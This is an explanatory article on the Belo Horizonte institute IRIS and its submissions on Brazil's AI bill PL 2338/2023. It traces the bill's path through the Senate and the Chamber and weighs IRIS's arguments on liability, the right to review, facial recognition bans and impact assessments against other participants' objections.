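# IRIS (Belo Horizonte) on Brazil's AI regulation and bill PL 2338/2023

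## What is IRIS, and which bills was it responding to?

The Instituto de Referência em Internet e Sociedade (IRIS) is a research centre in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, that works on human rights in the digital world. Since 2022 it has taken part in the debate over the country's first general law on artificial intelligence. The main text is now PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill), which the Senate passed in December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, has yet to vote on it.

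IRIS says it was founded in 2015, is independent and interdisciplinary, and aims to produce and communicate scientific knowledge about the internet and society. AI is one of its several interests. Its English-language posts on AI begin in 2017 with one about a symposium on AI and inclusion. Later posts cover autonomous weapons; COMPAS, American software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend; and, in May 2022, the Senate's work on an AI law. Its newest posts, from late 2025 and early 2026, deal mostly with encryption and surveillance.

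IRIS also belongs to the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of Brazilian digital rights organisations. In its August 2023 technical note, *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023), the coalition argued that regulation would enable responsible use of AI and serve innovation, education and public administration. According to the Senate's running record of the bill, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the two organisations sent separate witnesses to the Senate. Fernanda Rodrigues, IRIS's research coordinator, spoke on 26 October 2023, and Paula Guedes spoke for the coalition's AI working group on 2 July 2024. The coalition's note is therefore weak evidence of what IRIS itself asked for.

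### A law of principles

The first AI bill to pass either house was PL 21/2020, by Eduardo Bismarck, a deputy from Ceará. The Chamber passed it in September 2021. Only the left-wing party Psol voted against it, according to Congresso em Foco's *Câmara aprova auxílio social para gás de cozinha*. The deputies then rejected two amendments from the Workers' Party (PT). One would have required an impact study, with a public report, before anyone developed a high-risk AI project. The other concerned ways for users to participate effectively in preventing discrimination by AI programs.

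A later Senado Federal report on the pending AI bills summarised the bill's remaining text as foundations, principles and guidelines. The bill relied heavily on self-regulation, and IRIS was among its critics.

A law of principles sets fairness, transparency, safety and privacy as goals for everyone who builds or uses AI, but it does not specify who must do what, or when. For example, a firm that filters job applications with software trained on its own past hiring must not discriminate, but it has no specific duty to check the software beforehand. A rejected applicant has to find out that software made the choice, collect evidence of bias from a system she cannot inspect, and persuade a judge that a general word such as "non-discrimination" covers her case. Brazil's 2018 data protection law, the LGPD, already lets her ask for a review of an automated decision, but only after the decision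 has been made. A law of principles does have advantages. It goes out of date slowly, small companies can follow it at little cost, and a legislature can agree on it without settling many specifics.

### The commission of jurists and the turn to risk

In 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up a commission of jurists to draft a replacement for the Chamber's bill, PL 21/2020, and two other pending bills. The commission had eighteen members and 120 days to do its work. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, presided, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor, was rapporteur, responsible for writing the report. Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), the minutes of the first meeting on 30 March 2022, shows that the design of the replacement was still open.

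Cueva said there was already relative consensus on at least five principles, including transparency, robustness and human-centred values. Ana Frazão, another member of the commission, thought her colleagues would probably agree on principles and aims but differ over how to achieve them. If she was right, a bill limited to principles would have left those differences unresolved.

Cueva thought one of the hard choices ahead was how far the law should rest on principles. He considered it risky to answer questions that nobody had yet formulated. But he also pointed to the draft then under discussion in the European Union, which singled out certain activities in advance for heavier rules. His examples were subliminal techniques, the exploitation of people made vulnerable by age or disability, and some forms of biometric identification. Danilo Doneda, a member who had praised Brazil's earlier internet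 and data protection laws, warned that AI lacked the reasonably firm concepts Congress had when it wrote those laws.

The alternative that Cueva described is risk-based regulation, in which rules are stricter for uses of AI that could do more harm. First, someone, usually the company that supplies or uses the system, makes a preliminary assessment of what the system is for, whom it affects and how badly things could go wrong. The result determines the use's risk class, which in turn determines the duties. The Brazilian bill forbids uses that pose *excessive risk*, in some cases with exceptions. It allows *high risk* uses under extra duties, such as an algorithmic impact assessment, which is a documented study of the harm a system could do to people's rights and of the measures taken against it. Everything below high risk carries lighter, general obligations.

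The law mostly classifies uses of a technology rather than the technology itself. Face-matching software can unlock a phone or pick a suspect out of a crowd for the police. The mathematics may be much the same, but a mistake in the second use can deprive someone of their freedom, one of the harms Mendes listed at the first meeting. She also mentioned wrong medical diagnoses and hiring systems built on biased historical data. If a law classes recruitment as high-risk, a firm that filters job applicants with software has to examine it for discrimination and record what it finds, which gives applicants and the authorities a document to start from.

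A risk-based law also has weaknesses. Because a system's duties depend on its risk class, companies have an incentive to argue for a low one, and a supplier that assesses its own product is not neutral. An authority must therefore be able to check and change the classification. The lists of forbidden and high-risk uses can also fall behind the technology, which was essentially Cueva's worry about premature answers. PL 2338/2023 lists principles, as PL 21/2020 does, but it also imposes specific duties, many of which apply before any harm has occurred. The PT amendment that the Chamber rejected in 2021 already contained much of this idea, since it would have required a prior and public impact study for high-risk projects.

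Bruno Bioni, a member of the commission, explained that two of the three phases of its working plan were for listening to society, through public hearings, written contributions and an international seminar. IRIS sent written proposals. The commission delivered its final report in December 2022, with a draft bill based on risk classes.

### PL 2338/2023 in the Senate

Pacheco introduced the draft under his own name. Secondary accounts disagree on whether he did so in April or May, but the Senate registered PL 2338/2023 on 3 May 2023, according to the Senado Federal record. In the first article of *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, Pacheco (2023) proposed general national rules for developing, implementing and using AI responsibly, to protect fundamental rights and ensure safe and reliable systems.

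On 16 August 2023 the Senate's leadership joined the new bill to the older ones, including PL 21/2020, and sent them to a temporary internal committee on AI, the CTIA. Senator Eduardo Gomes, who had opened the jurists' first meeting the year before, became the committee's rapporteur. The committee held ten hearings from 17 October to 1 November. At the first, five members of the commission of jurists discussed their report.

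IRIS spoke on 26 October, at a hearing on what the committee called the central aspects of AI regulation. The agenda covered the choice between principle-based and risk-based regulation, legal liability, human supervision and multistakeholder governance, in which government, companies, researchers and civil society all take part in oversight. The ten speakers came from universities, business associations, civil society and the Ministry of Justice. The ministry's speaker, Estela Aranha, had sat on the commission of jurists.

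Gomes presented his first report in June 2024 and kept revising it until the day of the vote. Four more hearings took place in between. One dealt with risk classes. Another dealt with governance and impact assessments, and its speakers included Google, the banking federation Febraban and the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat. Artists' organisations had been asking since April for the bill to protect their works. The last hearing, on 4 September, was about self-regulation and good practice, so the approach behind PL 21/2020 was still being discussed. By December senators had filed nearly 200 amendments in the committee.

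The CTIA approved Gomes's text on 5 December 2024. Brasil de Fato reported that the government and opposition had reached a deal after a dispute over passages that would have required AI systems to respect the integrity of information and combat disinformation. Gomes removed some passages to get the agreement. The vote was symbolic, meaning that members did not register individual votes, so it is little evidence of how much support each part of the bill had.

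Five days later, on 10 December, the full Senate adopted the committee's substitute text with one change of wording. Gomes had recommended rejecting all the floor amendments that their sponsors had not withdrawn, and none passed. The Senado Federal record lists Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta as opposed. The same decision archived seven other AI bills, including PL 21/2020, the bill of principles that the Chamber had passed more than three years earlier.

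### The Chamber, and where the bill stands

The Senate sent PL 2338/2023 to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. On 4 April, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ordered a special committee for the bill, with 34 full members and 34 substitutes, according to Congresso em Foco's *Hugo determina criação de comissão especial para regulamentação da IA* (2025). Luísa Canziani chaired it and Aguinaldo Ribeiro became rapporteur. The committee's programme, Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), scheduled hearings from June to September, followed by a report and a vote. The opening hearing was to return to the question the jurists had faced in 2022, covering the definition of AI and the advantages and drawbacks of possible regulatory models.

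Ribeiro had said he would hold a vote that year, but none took place, as Correio Braziliense's *IA pode gerar novo embate entre os Poderes* (2025) noted in late December. On 8 December, the federal government had sent Congress a separate bill to set up the national system for AI regulation and governance. The lawyers' institute IAB Nacional pointed out in its *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2026) that PL 2338/2023 already contains such a system, led by the data protection authority, the ANPD.

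In early June 2026, Motta wanted the committee to vote by 9 June and the full Chamber by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June he ruled out a vote that week. Lins (2026) reports his reasons in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*: Ribeiro had not finished the report, other business was blocking the Chamber's agenda, and talks with the Senate were continuing. The talks matter because a bill amended by the Chamber goes back to the Senate, where senators could undo the changes if the two houses had no prior agreement.

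By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 3 August Congress's advisory council on social communication discussed whether journalists and other content producers should be paid when AI tools use their material, according to *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026) from Senado Notícias, the Senate's news service. On 1 October Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) described the bill as still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it.

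No report of a Chamber vote on PL 2338/2023 had appeared by early December 2026. The AI bill is not yet law, and the latest version that either house has approved is the Senate's text of December 2024. It is easy to confuse with a bill on large technology companies that the deputies passed on 3 December. According to Vilanova (2026), in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*, that bill concerns competition and would stop big platforms from favouring their own products.

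## What did IRIS ask the commission of jurists for in 2022?

IRIS asked the commission to turn PL 21/2020's recommendations into enforceable duties. The Senate's copy of the submission, *Contribuição escrita do IRIS à Comissão de juristas*, by Rodrigues, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022), includes a covering e-mail from Luíza Brandão dated 10 June 2022, the last day for written contributions. IRIS published the same text as *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial*, by Silva, Rodrigues and colleagues. An English translation, *Brazilian Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, by Silva, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022), followed in August.

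Paulo Rená da Silva Santarém, one of the six authors, had already spoken for IRIS at a commission hearing on 28 April, on a panel that the Senado Federal listed under foundations and principles. In a May blog post for IRIS, *Artificial intelligence in Brazil* (2022), he called PL 21/2020 "a tragedy" and suggested that its wording was deliberately weak. The post carries a note that the opinions are the author's. The submission is milder in tone and includes praise for a few of the bill's provisions.

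The commission received 103 written contributions totaling more than 2,000 pages. Its final report, Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), describes a fairly clear split over PL 21/2020. The great majority of business contributions praised a law built on principles, while several civil society groups called it insufficient. IRIS was among these groups and gave its reasons under eight themes.

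### Principles and transparency

The version of PL 21/2020 that the Câmara dos Deputados passed included a principle of non-discrimination, which article 5 described as mitigating the possibility that people use AI for discriminatory, unlawful or abusive ends. Another principle recommended that developers and operators seek to identify and reduce biases that conflict with existing law. IRIS thought both principles were too weak. Mitigating a possibility is less than preventing it, a recommendation is not binding, and the bill set no consequence for ignoring either principle.

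IRIS wanted a duty to avoid such uses and an explicit principle of anti-racism. It based its legal argument on the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which Brazil brought into force by decree in January 2022, a little over three months after the Chamber's vote. The convention has the rank of a constitutional amendment, as the Senado Federal notes, so an ordinary law should not fall short of it. IRIS also cited a series of supposedly isolated cases reported in the press. In one, a facial recognition system in the state of Ceará included a photograph of the American actor Michael B. Jordan as a suspect in a massacre.

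According to the IRIS post, the Coalizão Direitos na Rede had made a related complaint that the commission itself had no black or indigenous members. On its own, a principle naming racism would have had the same weakness that IRIS found in the others, so it would have depended on the duties and controls that IRIS requested elsewhere in the document.

PL 21/2020 gave people the right to know when they were communicating with an AI system, such as a chatbot, and who operated it. They could also learn the general criteria that guided the system, but only if it posed a potentially relevant risk to fundamental rights, and subject to trade secrets.

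IRIS compared this list with article 20 of the LGPD, which entitles people to clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind an automated decision that affects their interests. Article 20 also protects trade secrets but has no threshold of relevant risk. IRIS therefore called the bill a step backwards. It cited UNESCO's position that people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision and contest it, and the European Commission's view that transparency requires traceable decisions.

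"Step backwards" is somewhat too strong. PL 21/2020 would not have repealed article 20 of the LGPD, and it listed harmony with the LGPD among its foundations, so a rejected job applicant would have kept her right under that article. IRIS had a stronger case in saying that a law written specifically for AI offered her less than a general law already did.

### Definitions and territorial scope

IRIS asked for new definitions, together with new rights, risk management obligations and means of enforcement. PL 21/2020 defined one term, "artificial intelligence system". The European Union's proposed AI Act, which IRIS used for comparison throughout, defined 44. These covered the people involved (supplier, importer, user), the stages of a product's life (placing it on the market, putting it into service) and the kinds of data (training, validation, testing). Definitions establish who must carry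 out a duty and when it applies. For example, a rule that suppliers must check training data before sale cannot work unless the law defines "supplier" and "training data". IRIS saw the single definition as a sign that the bill imposed few duties that needed defined terms.

IRIS accepted the bill's definition, which gave examples of AI techniques without closing the list. It thought an open list was right for a family of technologies that changes quickly. IRIS also approved of leaving out automation that only follows preset parameters and cannot learn from its surroundings, as did Brasscom, an association of technology companies. IRIS did not discuss a drawback of this exclusion, which is that a program that refuses welfare claims by fixed rules would fall outside the law, however many people it harmed.

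Abranet (2022), an association of more than 400 internet companies, wrote to the commission on the same day as IRIS and objected to the open list. It argued that a company could not be sure whether the law covered its product. It proposed an annex naming the techniques that count as AI, taken from the same European proposal that IRIS was citing. A closed list makes planning easier for companies, but Congress or a regulator would have to update it whenever developers found a new technique.

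The bill's territorial reach was also vague. Article 1 referred to developing and applying AI "in Brazil" but gave no test for systems that operate across borders. It is unclear, for example, whether a foreign company that scores Brazilian job applicants on servers abroad is applying AI in Brazil. The government's AI strategy acknowledged that the effects of AI cross borders, and IRIS noted that Brazil's internet and data protection laws had specific mechanisms for such cases.

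IRIS offered article 2 of the European proposal as a model. That article would cover suppliers wherever they were based, users within the EU, and suppliers and users elsewhere whose activities had effects in the EU. IRIS conceded that authorities would struggle to inspect companies abroad. It asked for more specific criteria but did not draft any.

### Who should pay for harm?

IRIS called the bill's provisions on civil liability "at once inconsistent and harmful". Article 6 required future lawmakers to base liability on fault unless a law provided otherwise. They also had to consider the extent of each company's part in the harm, and whether it could show reasonable efforts in line with international standards and best market practice. A victim would therefore have to prove negligence, and a company could argue in its defence that it had done what its competitors do.

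IRIS considered the bill inconsistent because it also referred to the consumer code and the LGPD without making clear which regime applied when, or what the default was. This criticism is only partly fair, because the same article made companies strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for harm to consumers and made public bodies responsible for harm their agents caused. The fault rule would therefore have mattered most for people who are neither customers of the company nor users of a public service, such as job applicants and employees. Even for consumers, each company would have been liable only for its own part in the harm, so a victim of several companies might have had to work out each one's share.

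IRIS built its alternative in steps:

1. A machine is legally a thing and cannot owe compensation, so the law has to choose among the people and organisations behind it.
2. Organisations, public or private, should bear strict liability according to their role in the supply chain. The liability could be joint, so that the victim can claim the whole sum from any of them, or subsidiary, so that one pays only if another does not.
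3. Whoever compensates the victim can then recover the money from others in the chain. Fault matters at this later stage, when the organisations divide the cost among themselves.
4. Individuals, such as employees, researchers, programmers and users, should be liable only exceptionally and only for proven fault. Even so, a court might reverse the burden of proof where the defendant is better placed to produce the evidence.

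Suppose a hiring program rejects a woman because of her race. The employer bought the program from a supplier, which had trained it on another company's data. Under a fault rule, she has to find out which of the three was careless, although they hold the evidence. Under IRIS's rule, she proves the harm and that the program caused it, and the employer compensates her. The employer can then pursue the supplier, using a contract and technical records that she never had. A programmer at the supplier would owe her nothing unless someone proved that the programmer was at fault or, if the burden of proof were reversed, unless the programmer could not show due care.

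Silva and colleagues pointed out that Brazilian law already contained this mechanism. PL 21/2020 itself used it for public bodies, which would pay the victim and then recover the money from a responsible agent who had acted with intent or fault. IRIS wanted to extend the mechanism to the AI supply chain.

IRIS's underlying reason was that AI systems will sometimes be wrong, and if companies do not pay for the damage, the people harmed will. In a country as unequal as Brazil, it argued, these will mostly be people who are already vulnerable. It called releasing companies from this burden "not democratic, or even rational, from an economic point of view". The economic claim needed more support than IRIS gave it. Strict liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm, but it also raises the cost of offering a product, and IRIS did not weigh these effects against each other.

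David Vladeck, a speaker at the commission's international seminar that June, did compare them. Senado Federal reported his example of a driverless car with thousands of components, where it may be practically impossible to tell after a crash which one failed. He said that holding the manufacturer liable is simple and at least secures some compensation, but can put a heavy economic burden on the manufacturer alone. He suggested some form of insurance. Another speaker, Mafalda Miranda Barbosa, agreed with IRIS's starting point. She found the idea of making the algorithm itself liable attractive but thought lawmakers should reject it.

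Abranet took no position on civil liability. The fault rule had met strong opposition elsewhere, including in an open letter from a group of jurists to the Senate in October 2021. *Nem subjetiva, nem objetiva* (Fernandes, 2022) reported that jurists at the commission's May hearings had also rejected it. Many of them thought the civil and consumer codes were already enough, and that one general rule for very different kinds of AI would be useless or even dangerous. IRIS, by contrast, wanted a categorical rule in the new law.

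Fernandes, who founded the Recife research institute IP.rec but was writing in a personal capacity, rejected both fault-based and strict liability. He saw the fault rule as defending "break first, apologise later" innovation, and noted that it rewards a company for staying silent about evidence only it has. But full strict liability, as in Brazil's law on nuclear damage, limits the defendant to the defences the law itself allows. He proposed a middle category, closer to an owner's liability for an animal or an employer's for an employee, in which the law imposes liability but allows certain defences.

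His distance from IRIS may be small in practice, since by his own account much of what other lawyers call strict liability belongs in this middle category. But he did expose a gap in IRIS's position, which never listed the defences a company should have. IRIS was open to treating suppliers differently if the rule was coherent, but it did not link liability to a system's level of risk, as the commission's draft later did. Claimants who no longer had to prove fault would still have to prove harm, and IRIS admitted that courts would still have trouble deciding when a non-material injury deserves compensation, as they already had with data leaks.

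### Why "solely" matters in the right to review

IRIS wanted human oversight throughout the life of any AI system that could affect fundamental rights. People should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, stop it, interpret its results and reverse its decisions. A supplier would have to meet these conditions before selling the system or putting it into service.

PL 21/2020 also lacked a right to have a decision reviewed. The LGPD has one, but article 20 covers only decisions made *solely* by automated processing. Consider a city office that uses software to score applications for a housing benefit:

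1. The software recommends refusing 300 applications.
2. An official opens the list, reads none of the files and confirms every refusal.
3. One applicant asks for a review under article 20.
4. The office replies that an official took the decision, so it was not solely automated and the right does not apply.

The applicant's claim failed because of the official's click, even though she changed nothing. The condition also lets an institution easily avoid the law by adding a person at the end of the process without changing anything else.

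IRIS had evidence that the problem was real. It had worked with other organisations on a policy paper about AI in the public sector by Transparência Brasil, a group that monitors government. The paper found that Brazilian officials often used automated tools to support decisions, but that the decisions were generally not solely automated. It warned that if courts read article 20 literally, the right to review "can almost never be claimed", and it recommended a generous reading of "solely". IRIS went further in its own submission and asked for a right to review without the "solely" condition, above all for decisions by public authorities.

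It also insisted that a human carry out the review, to consider circumstances that the system may have judged badly, such as an applicant's sudden loss of income. Running the same software on the same data again would probably produce the same refusal.

Abranet cited the same article to argue against a new rule. It said that article 20 already applies to AI whenever a system processes personal data, so a second rule would duplicate it, and that new rules on matters existing law covers could hold back development. The duplication argument holds only if the existing right works. It may not work for decisions where the human step is nominal, and in those cases the rule IRIS wanted would add to existing law.

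IRIS's proposal has its own problems. Almost every office decision now involves a computer, so without the word "solely" the law must define how much automation triggers the right in some other way, and IRIS offered no threshold. A human reviewer can also approve refusals without reading them, as the first official did. The oversight conditions help because they require people who can interpret and reverse a result, but they do not guarantee that a reviewer has the time or incentive to do so.

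### Limits on harmful uses

PL 21/2020 required authorities to regulate AI systems in proportion to their concrete risks, weighed against the systems' benefits and the risks of similar systems without AI, but it contained no bans. IRIS considered a law that set no limits on excessively risky systems incompatible with principles such as the centrality of the human being.

IRIS again referred to the European proposal, which devoted a title to forbidden practices: covert manipulation of behaviour, exploitation of vulnerable groups such as children and people with disabilities, and general social scoring, in which an authority rates people on their conduct across many areas of life. IRIS did not say whether Brazil should copy, shorten or extend this list.

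IRIS gave most attention to facial recognition. The European text would have allowed police to identify people remotely and in real time in public places only under narrow exceptions. Brazilian authorities, meanwhile, were installing the technology quickly, mainly for public security, and IRIS described it as biased against minorities, especially black people. Silva and colleagues wrote that a ban in public security was "increasingly debated as a necessary measure". This wording leaves little doubt that they sympathised with a ban, but it is less direct than IRIS's outright demand for one in 2023.

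Others the commission consulted doubted that bans and lists were the right tool. Pam Dixon told the June seminar that prohibitions were not a sustainable way to handle high-risk systems, because moratoriums have historically been temporary. Barbosa preferred clear criteria for danger to fixed lists of high-risk systems, which lawmakers would constantly have to adapt. Abranet had some common ground with IRIS, since it favoured risk-based regulation over uniform rules for all AI, but it wanted regulators to grade risks case by case and sector by sector. IRIS argued that some uses were so dangerous that no grading would make them acceptable.

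### Enforcement and impact assessments

The last theme was enforcement. PL 21/2020 encouraged self-regulation through codes of conduct and guides to good practice, and allowed the codes to count as signs of compliance. IRIS accepted that codes could be useful alongside binding controls, but argued that on their own they might discourage compliance, since a company that ignored them would face no serious consequences.

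IRIS overstated the case when it said that the bill provided no inspection mechanisms. Article 8 instructed sectoral bodies to monitor how companies managed risk and to set rights and duties, and in high-risk cases authorities could request information about safety measures. But these powers depended on later regulations from the federal executive. The bill also contained no penalties, as a research centre on the judiciary at the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university, also told the commission.

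The main remedy IRIS proposed was a mandatory impact report, the algorithmic impact assessment of later debates. It should cover the use and operation of a system as well as its development, so that authorities could check a company's conduct before harm occurred. IRIS cited several precedents:

- Brazil's national environmental policy of 1981 and a 1986 resolution of the environmental council CONAMA, which provide for studies of projects that could damage the environment.
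- The LGPD, which provides for impact reports on the processing of personal data.
- Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, already in operation in 2022, which evaluates automated decision systems and ways to reduce their effects.

These examples show that such a duty would have precedents in Brazilian law, but they reveal little about whether the reports prevent harm. IRIS offered no evidence on how well the environmental or data protection versions had worked.

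PL 21/2020 would have required the government to study the likely impact of AI rules before adopting them. IRIS welcomed this because it could give civil society a larger part in rule-making, but warned that these studies must not obstruct regulation or relieve companies of their responsibility to prevent harm.

Abranet supported a detailed study of the regulation's effects but urged caution about impact reports from companies, which could burden innovation. It stressed that micro, small and medium-sized firms make up about 99% of Brazilian businesses, and asked that compliance costs depend on a system's risk and a company's size. It also wanted inspectors to take trade secrets into account. IRIS did not discuss small firms, and a duty to write a report for every system would burden them most.

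The banking federation Febraban disagreed more with IRIS. It wanted regulation based on principles and applied *ex post*, meaning that the authorities would act after a problem appeared, whereas the impact report was meant to prevent problems. Fecomercio SP, the São Paulo federation of commerce, liked principles as a starting point but doubted that they alone would secure adequate risk assessments. At the seminar, Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann took a position close to IRIS's, saying that the value of a self-regulatory tool depends on strict enforcement.

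IRIS did not tell the commission which body should receive the impact reports and inspect companies, whether the public should be able to read the reports, or what penalty a company should face for failing to write one.

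## What did IRIS tell the Senate on 26 October 2023, and what did others object?

IRIS told the senators to keep the risk-based design of PL 2338/2023, adapt it to Brazil's history of racism, and ban predictive policing and facial recognition in public spaces. Fernanda Rodrigues presented this position at the CTIA's eleventh meeting, which IRIS attended at Senator Alessandro Vieira's suggestion. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023), the verbatim record, shows that each speaker had ten minutes and Rodrigues had two more for closing remarks.

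The speaking order left little room for debate, since only three of the nine other invited speakers came before Rodrigues and she also went first in the closing round. Nobody criticised IRIS by name. Most objections concerned the bill she supported, and she had two minutes to answer them.

### Rodrigues's argument

Rodrigues began by rejecting the idea that regulation and innovation are opposed. She said that clear rules for companies and clear rights for the people AI affects could provide legal certainty, and so allow ethical and responsible innovation. Marcela Mattiuzzo, who spoke for Ibrac, an institute that studies competition, consumer affairs and trade, later made a similar point using seat belts as an example. Requiring them restricts car makers and costs them money, yet people now accept that the rule makes sense. Mattiuzzo's argument is more persuasive because it admits that a good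 rule can still restrict innovation.

Rodrigues continued that a law of principles and values would not be enough, because harm from AI, such as algorithmic discrimination, is in the news daily. She supported the bill's risk-based approach but wanted its risk classes to reflect Brazilian conditions. She said lawmakers should ask which tasks people can automate, which tasks it makes sense to automate and which tasks they must not automate. She argued that in Brazil this means paying particular attention to harm to Black people, given the country's history of slavery and the many studies that have found AI especially harmful to them.

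She did not name these studies, but the committee had already heard one relevant figure. *A Construção da Governança Algorítmica no Brasil* (Gomes, 2026), a University of Brasília dissertation on the CTIA's hearings, quotes Laura Schertel Mendes's testimony at the first hearing, where she cited a survey by Pablo Nunes in which 90% of the people arrested through facial recognition in Brazil were Black. The figure shows that these arrests fall mostly on Black people, but not how many were mistaken, and it would be more informative alongside the share of Black people among everyone the police arrest.

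Rodrigues said Brazil could not accept some technologies because their harm far exceeds any benefit. She singled out facial recognition in public spaces, especially for policing, and predictive policing, which uses data on past crimes to forecast future ones. She cited Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Take My Face out of Your Sights"), a national campaign to ban facial recognition in public security. She also argued that racism is built into Brazilian policing and criminal justice.

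This argument does not depend on the technology making mistakes. If the police already watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, an accurate camera would help them do so more efficiently. But the argument does not show whether a total ban is better than allowing narrow uses, such as searching for a missing child, and Rodrigues did not discuss exceptions.

For other systems, Rodrigues asked for strong inspection, including algorithmic impact assessments and audits. These should examine risks in depth before a product's launch and continue afterward, without becoming a "mere checklist" for companies. The later checks matter because a hiring program can pass its developer's tests and still reject Black applicants more often once an employer uses it on a different group of people. She did not say who should carry out the audits or whether the public should see the results.

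Finally, she repeated IRIS's 2022 request that the law mention anti-racism explicitly, again citing the Inter-American Convention against Racism. She acknowledged that Brazil already has rules against discrimination, but said that including the subject in the AI law would show society it was a priority. She quoted the researcher Tarcízio Silva, who wants people assessing algorithms to consider the structural nature of racism and the social relations in which the algorithms operate. Such an assessment would look at what police do after a facial match as well as how often the match is wrong.

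Rodrigues did not repeat IRIS's 2022 requests on strict liability and human review, although both subjects fell within the agenda in the Senado Federal's *Resultado da 11ª Reunião da CTIA* (2023). She said the time limit forced her to be selective.

### The coalition's list of bans

For further bans, Rodrigues recommended the Coalizão Direitos na Rede's technical note, which she said also called for prohibiting credit scoring, autonomous lethal weapons and emotion recognition. The note, by Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) of the research organisation LAPIN, proposes bans on autonomous lethal weapons and emotion recognition, but the remaining item on its list is *social* scoring (*crédito social*), not credit scoring.

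Credit scoring estimates whether someone will repay a debt, whereas social scoring rates people's conduct in general. Banning credit scoring would affect ordinary lending across the country. Azevedo and colleagues mention discrimination in lending, but when they argue for bans, they leave credit rating in the bill's high-risk class. Rodrigues probably confused the two terms.

Azevedo and colleagues give these reasons for the five bans:

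- **Facial recognition and other biometric identification in policing.** They want to ban both live and retrospective use. The technology works less well on Black people and women, they argue, and constant surveillance discourages people from exercising their rights, for instance by joining a protest.
- **Predictive policing.** Police data reflect past racism, so forecasts built on them send more police to the same communities. The bill put such systems in its high-risk class, which the authors saw as approving their use.
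- **Autonomous lethal weapons.** Humans have very little part in the decision to kill, and nobody can hold the operators fully accountable.
- **Emotion recognition.** There is no scientific basis for identifying emotions from facial expressions alone, and the practice invades people's privacy.
- **Social scoring.** It can unjustly restrict people's rights. The bill already prohibited a form of it by public authorities.

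One of their examples comes from Wales, where police tested facial recognition at public events. In one test, more than nine in ten of nearly 2,500 alerts identified an innocent person. The system could still have misjudged a much smaller share of the faces it scanned. If cameras scan 100,000 people, 20 of whom are wanted, and wrongly flag 1% of the others, about 98% of the alerts will be false even if the system finds all 20. The example is still a serious warning because police act on alerts. Better software would reduce the problem but not remove it.

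The authors also criticised the bill's exceptions for biometric identification by police. One exception covered crimes in progress but required a judge's prior authorisation, although Brazilian law lets anyone arrest a person caught in the act without a warrant. They concluded that the article would be unconstitutional from the start. The exception was badly drafted, but that alone does not show that a complete ban is necessary.

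Rodrigues argued for the bans on facial recognition and predictive policing on behalf of IRIS. She also told the senators that autonomous weapons and emotion recognition should be banned, so IRIS endorsed those bans too, though she gave no reasons of her own. Her recommendation does not show that IRIS agreed with every other proposal in the note.

### Objections to how the bill handled risk

Mattiuzzo accepted risk-based regulation but objected that the bill varied companies' duties with risk while giving the people affected the same rights at every risk level, with no guidance on adapting them. For example, if a shop that uses AI to recommend shoes and a bank that uses it to refuse loans owe their customers the same explanation, the rule will be too demanding for the shop or too lenient for the bank.

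Rodrigues spoke after Mattiuzzo but did not answer this objection, though Estela Aranha of the Ministry of Justice did. She said the rights were general, but what they required would depend on a system's impact. For example, when an algorithm sets a platform worker's pay, the worker must be able to know how much each job will pay. Aranha also explained why the commission of jurists had put rights in an AI bill when the European proposal had not: Europe's data protection law already provided many of them, including human review. Her answer justifies having general rights, but companies would still need the guidance that Mattiuzzo found missing.

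Leonardo Parentoni, a law and technology researcher at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, wanted rules to depend on how far AI replaces human decisions, and he proposed three levels. At the lowest, a phone's voice assistant suggests a restaurant, perhaps because the restaurant has paid for the recommendation, and the user decides whether to go. Parentoni thought this was lawful even if the payment was secret. At the highest, a robot performs surgery or a car drives itself, and he thought the law should demand more accuracy, transparency and explanation. He said that regulating systems that only recommend would suffocate small and medium-sized Brazilian companies.

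Parentoni's rule fits policing badly. A facial recognition system usually suggests a match and leaves an officer to decide what to do, so the rule would seem to group it with the voice assistant. Yet he also said that public security was a strategic area in which the law should demand the highest available accuracy. Rodrigues did not respond to him. IRIS's 2022 request to drop the word "solely" from the right to review suggests a possible answer, which is that the number of decisions people actually change shows their control better than whether someone formally makes the final choice.

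Parentoni also objected to classing whole sectors as high-risk. Adriana Rollo, of the International Artificial Intelligence Association, gave the example of a Brazilian start-up whose software reads medical reports to shorten the wait between a breast cancer diagnosis and treatment. She said it carried no risk but would count as high-risk because it was used in health care. "No risk" is too strong, since software that overlooks an urgent report could delay treatment. But her underlying point is sound, because a tool that sorts reports needs different rules from one that performs surgery. Answering Rodrigues's question about which tasks people should automate also requires judging particular uses, and the bans she proposed applied to uses, not sectors.

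Rollo also opposed the bill's liability rules. She said that nobody holds a knife maker responsible for a stabbing, so the law should pursue whoever caused the harm. The comparison works when someone deliberately misuses AI, but less well when a system fails in normal use, which is more like a knife blade snapping while someone cuts bread. She also said that a small AI supplier could face strict liability towards a much larger business customer that was able to negotiate its own contract. This example is harder to dismiss, and Rodrigues did not answer it.

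Ana Carla Bliacheriene, a professor at the University of São Paulo, made the broadest criticism of the bill's method, arguing that the bill was presented as risk-based but relied on fear and punishment. In her view, a proper risk analysis would identify the risks, collect data, analyse them quantitatively and qualitatively, choose an assessment model and communicate the results. Measures to reduce the risks would come next, and only then a legislative proposal. She said the drafters had not followed this process.

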